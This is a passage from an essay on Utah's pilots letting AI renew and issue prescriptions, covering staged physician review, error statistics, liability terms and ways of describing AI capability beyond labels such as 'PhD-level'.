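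Doctronic's plan loosens supervision in stages. Its physicians review the first 250 requests for each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Then the AI works alone, with a random check of about 10% of prescriptions, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In early November, ten months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

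About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit either. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought posed little danger to ordinary users.

*Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post, gives later figures, drawing on data published by the Utah radio station KUER. People made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The totals don't show whether the rest went uncompleted because the AI turned away doubtful cases, which would be a good habit in a new prescriber.

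Doctronic says its AI agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing those figures for the state. In 13 of the renewals that doctors had reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had a safety concern. That would be about 2% if the doctors reviewed 600 renewals, or about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of safety. Doctors who see an AI's recommendation before they decide may accept it too readily, and they may miss the same problems when they work from the same limited information. Some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests. The post quotes researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who found nothing in the public documents showing that the AI has access to patients' test results. Without that access, they wrote, its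 rules can't use the results to decide when to escalate a case.

### A residency of 100 patients

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October, goes further because its AI writes new prescriptions. Adults with acne that isn't severe send photos of their face and answer questions. The AI then chooses a topical treatment, but only from a preapproved set, and it can't prescribe pills. The service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

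A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews each day's decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

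The stages look much like the levels of supervision in a residency, but Nolla's AI does one small job rather than learning a whole specialty as a resident does. So the pilot is closer to a single entrustable professional activity, such as admitting a new patient.

| | A physician in training | Nolla's AI in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Test before seeing patients | Medical school and licensing exams | Outside doctors and officials reviewed the program's design |
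| Scope | Widens as the resident learns | A fixed set of acne treatments |
| Supervisor | An attending physician | A team of physicians that includes the company's medical adviser |
| Reason for loosening supervision | The supervisor judges that the trainee is ready | The number of patients treated, along with any benchmarks in the company's plan |
| Length of permission | A license the doctor must renew | One year, unless the state extends it |

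The use of patient numbers is less crude than it looks. The state's application form, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks companies what results would justify moving to the next stage and how they would go back a stage if results got worse. Even so, 100 patients can't reveal much about rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n patients would be

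(1 − p)^n

An AI with a 3% error rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect record over 100 patients, so a clean first stage would be good evidence only that the rate was below roughly 3%. After 500 clean cases, the limit would be about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company's terms of use from excluding or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. By contrast, Doctronic's terms cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration, according to the researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine, although the company carries malpractice insurance. Nolla's contract also bars advertising that implies the state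 endorses the product. Without that ban, a company could easily turn "approved by Utah" into another credential analogy.

The state's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, but it was still in committee when Penn LDI wrote about it.

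In November Utah's AI office published a draft law that would define who counts as a supervisor. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed professional to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, with the power to reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many cases to judge properly wouldn't count. By this standard, Nolla's AI gets meaningful review only for its first 100 patients, and a resident under the loosest level of supervision wouldn't get it.

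AI that acts without such review could operate only under a temporary sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Patients could sue whoever controls the system as if that party were a health care provider. If the bill passes, Utah would come close to providing one of the main functions of a license, even though the AI would not be licensed.

### Where software isn't like a trainee

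A resident learns from every correction, but Nolla's AI will treat its 101st patient just as it would have treated its first unless the company changes it. If the company does change it, the first 100 cases are weaker evidence about the new version. A license can last for years because a doctor's skills rarely change overnight, but an AI company can replace its model in an evening. The newer model can be worse at some things, as GPT-6 Astra was at office tasks.

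A license for AI would therefore have to specify a version and how much the company could change it before retesting. Utah's draft law moves toward this by requiring hospitals to record which version of each tool they run.

An AI's mistakes can also affect far more people at once. Suppose that 1,000 doctors each have 100 patients who take a certain pair of drugs, and that each doctor has a 1% chance of not knowing that the combination is dangerous. About ten doctors will get it wrong, affecting about 1,000 patients. Now suppose one AI treats all 100,000 patients and has the same 1% chance of not knowing. Usually nobody is harmed, but one time in a hundred every patient gets the wrong advice, and a second opinion from another copy of the AI wouldn't help. The average harm is the same, but a regulator might reasonably demand a much lower chance of error from the AI.

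On the other hand, the company could correct the mistake for all 100,000 patients at once. A medical board might never find the ten doctors, and if it did, it would have to reach each one separately.

AI has the clearest advantage in testing. A tester needs about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error to show, with the same confidence, that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 cases. No doctor could sit an exam that long, but an AI could take it in a day and again after every update. A larger test makes a lucky score less likely, but it doesn't make written cases any more like real patients, so a regulator would still need something like Utah's first stage.

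Professional discipline is harder to copy. The threat of losing her license, and with it her living, gives a doctor a reason to be careful. A model has no career to lose, and if it lost its license, its maker might release a slightly altered version under another name. For the threat to work, a license would need to cover the company as well as the model. Even that has limits, as the sale of Character.AI in bankruptcy shows.

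Together, these differences make "licensed like a doctor" a misleading description of what would work, though none of them makes licensing impossible. The better parts of the Utah pilots are a narrow task, a set amount of checking and a company that can't disclaim liability.

### Describing tasks instead of people

A regulator still has to know which tasks an AI can handle. Lexin Zhou and colleagues offered a way to find out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their method, ADeLe, rates a task's demands on 18 scales, where 0 means no demand and 5 means a very high one. Some scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Others cover areas of knowledge, or how unusual the task is.

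A hard chemistry question, for instance, might rate 4 for scientific knowledge and 1 for understanding what another person wants. A client's vague request for a new logo might have the reverse ratings. A PhD in chemistry is some evidence that a person can do the first task, but very little evidence that they can do the second.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o follow written guidelines to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of demand, and then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities form a profile, which someone can compare with the demands of a new task.

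The ratings also exposed problems with the benchmarks. One benchmark that used civil service exam questions to test logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge, so a low score could mean either poor logic or missing facts.

A program trained on the ratings was about 88% accurate at predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would get a particular question right. That is useful, but if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The method beat the simpler ones the researchers tried. However, they tested it on benchmark questions, not on week-long projects. A task could also be hard for an AI for a reason that none of the 18 scales covers.

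In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim someone wants to make from a score, rather than with the task, and then ask what evidence that claim needs. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is direct evidence that a model can solve problems on mathematics tests. Concluding that the model can reason in general also requires showing that the test covers the relevant kinds of reasoning, that its results agree with other measures of reasoning, and that they hold up in new settings.

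This is close to Michael Kane's approach to exams for people, but Salaudeen and colleagues adapted it to a field where one group builds the benchmark, a company reports the score, and a hospital or school decides what to do with it. The hospital can use their framework to identify which descriptions it shouldn't believe yet, but the framework doesn't produce a description by itself.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, keeps human grades such as "expert" but defines them more carefully. It calls a system "Competent" if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. It rates narrow systems separately from general ones, so a program can be superhuman at chess without being an expert in anything else. It also separates autonomy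 from performance. By these definitions, Altman's "expert in anything" would have needed evidence from a very wide range of tasks.

But a percentile depends on who the skilled adults are. GPT-4's bar exam score was at about the 90th percentile of February candidates but below the 50th percentile of first-time candidates who passed. The same answers would rate it "Expert" against the first group and below "Competent" against the second. The scale also has no level above "Superhuman", so a model that narrowly beats the best human at mathematics would get the same rating as one that proves the Riemann hypothesis.

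### Rewriting "PhD-level"

OpenAI's claim that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" can serve as a test of whether a plainer description is practical. A version that a chemist could act on might read:

> On 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, o1 got about 78% right. A group of PhD holders got just under 70%, but we have not said how many there were, how long they had or what they could look up. o1 got more than a third of the chemistry questions wrong. We did not measure how dangerous its mistakes could be in a laboratory, so a qualified chemist should check any answer before you use it. If an answer is wrong, we owe you at most $100 or what you paid us in the past year, whichever is greater.

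The last sentence reflects OpenAI's terms of December 2024. This paragraph wouldn't work as an advertisement, but it gives the task, the comparison group and the error rate. It also states who has to check the work, who bears the consequences of a mistake, and what OpenAI left out. The chemist learns that o1 might be worth consulting, but that she shouldn't mix anything based only on its answer.

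Nolla's pilot already has most of such a description, because the state required the company to specify the task, the checks and the liability in advance. The main thing missing is how serious the worst errors are. If clinicians disagreed with up to 4% of the AI's recommendations, a patient would want to know whether those clinicians would have chosen a slightly different cream or sent her to a doctor at once.

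The best defence of "PhD-level" is that people need short descriptions and every summary loses something. Few people choosing a chatbot will read a paragraph, let alone 18 scores. "Board-certified" doesn't reveal a doctor's error rate either, and patients still find it useful. "PhD-level" also conveyed some real news in 2024, when AI had begun to answer science questions that most educated people can't. Someone who ignored it as hype would have been badly prepared for 2026.

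This is a good argument for brevity, but a short description doesn't have to be a human grade. Some evidence suggests that people without special training can use a plain fact about errors. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When they heard that an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient. When they also heard that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, 48.8% did. Mock jurors pay closer attention than people glancing at an advertisement, but one extra fact was enough to produce this difference.

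A company that wants a slogan could say that its model "beat a group of PhD holders on a science quiz". Like "PhD-level", this leaves out nearly everything in the longer description, but it is true, and few people would take it as a reason to trust the model with unrelated work such as preparing their tax return.
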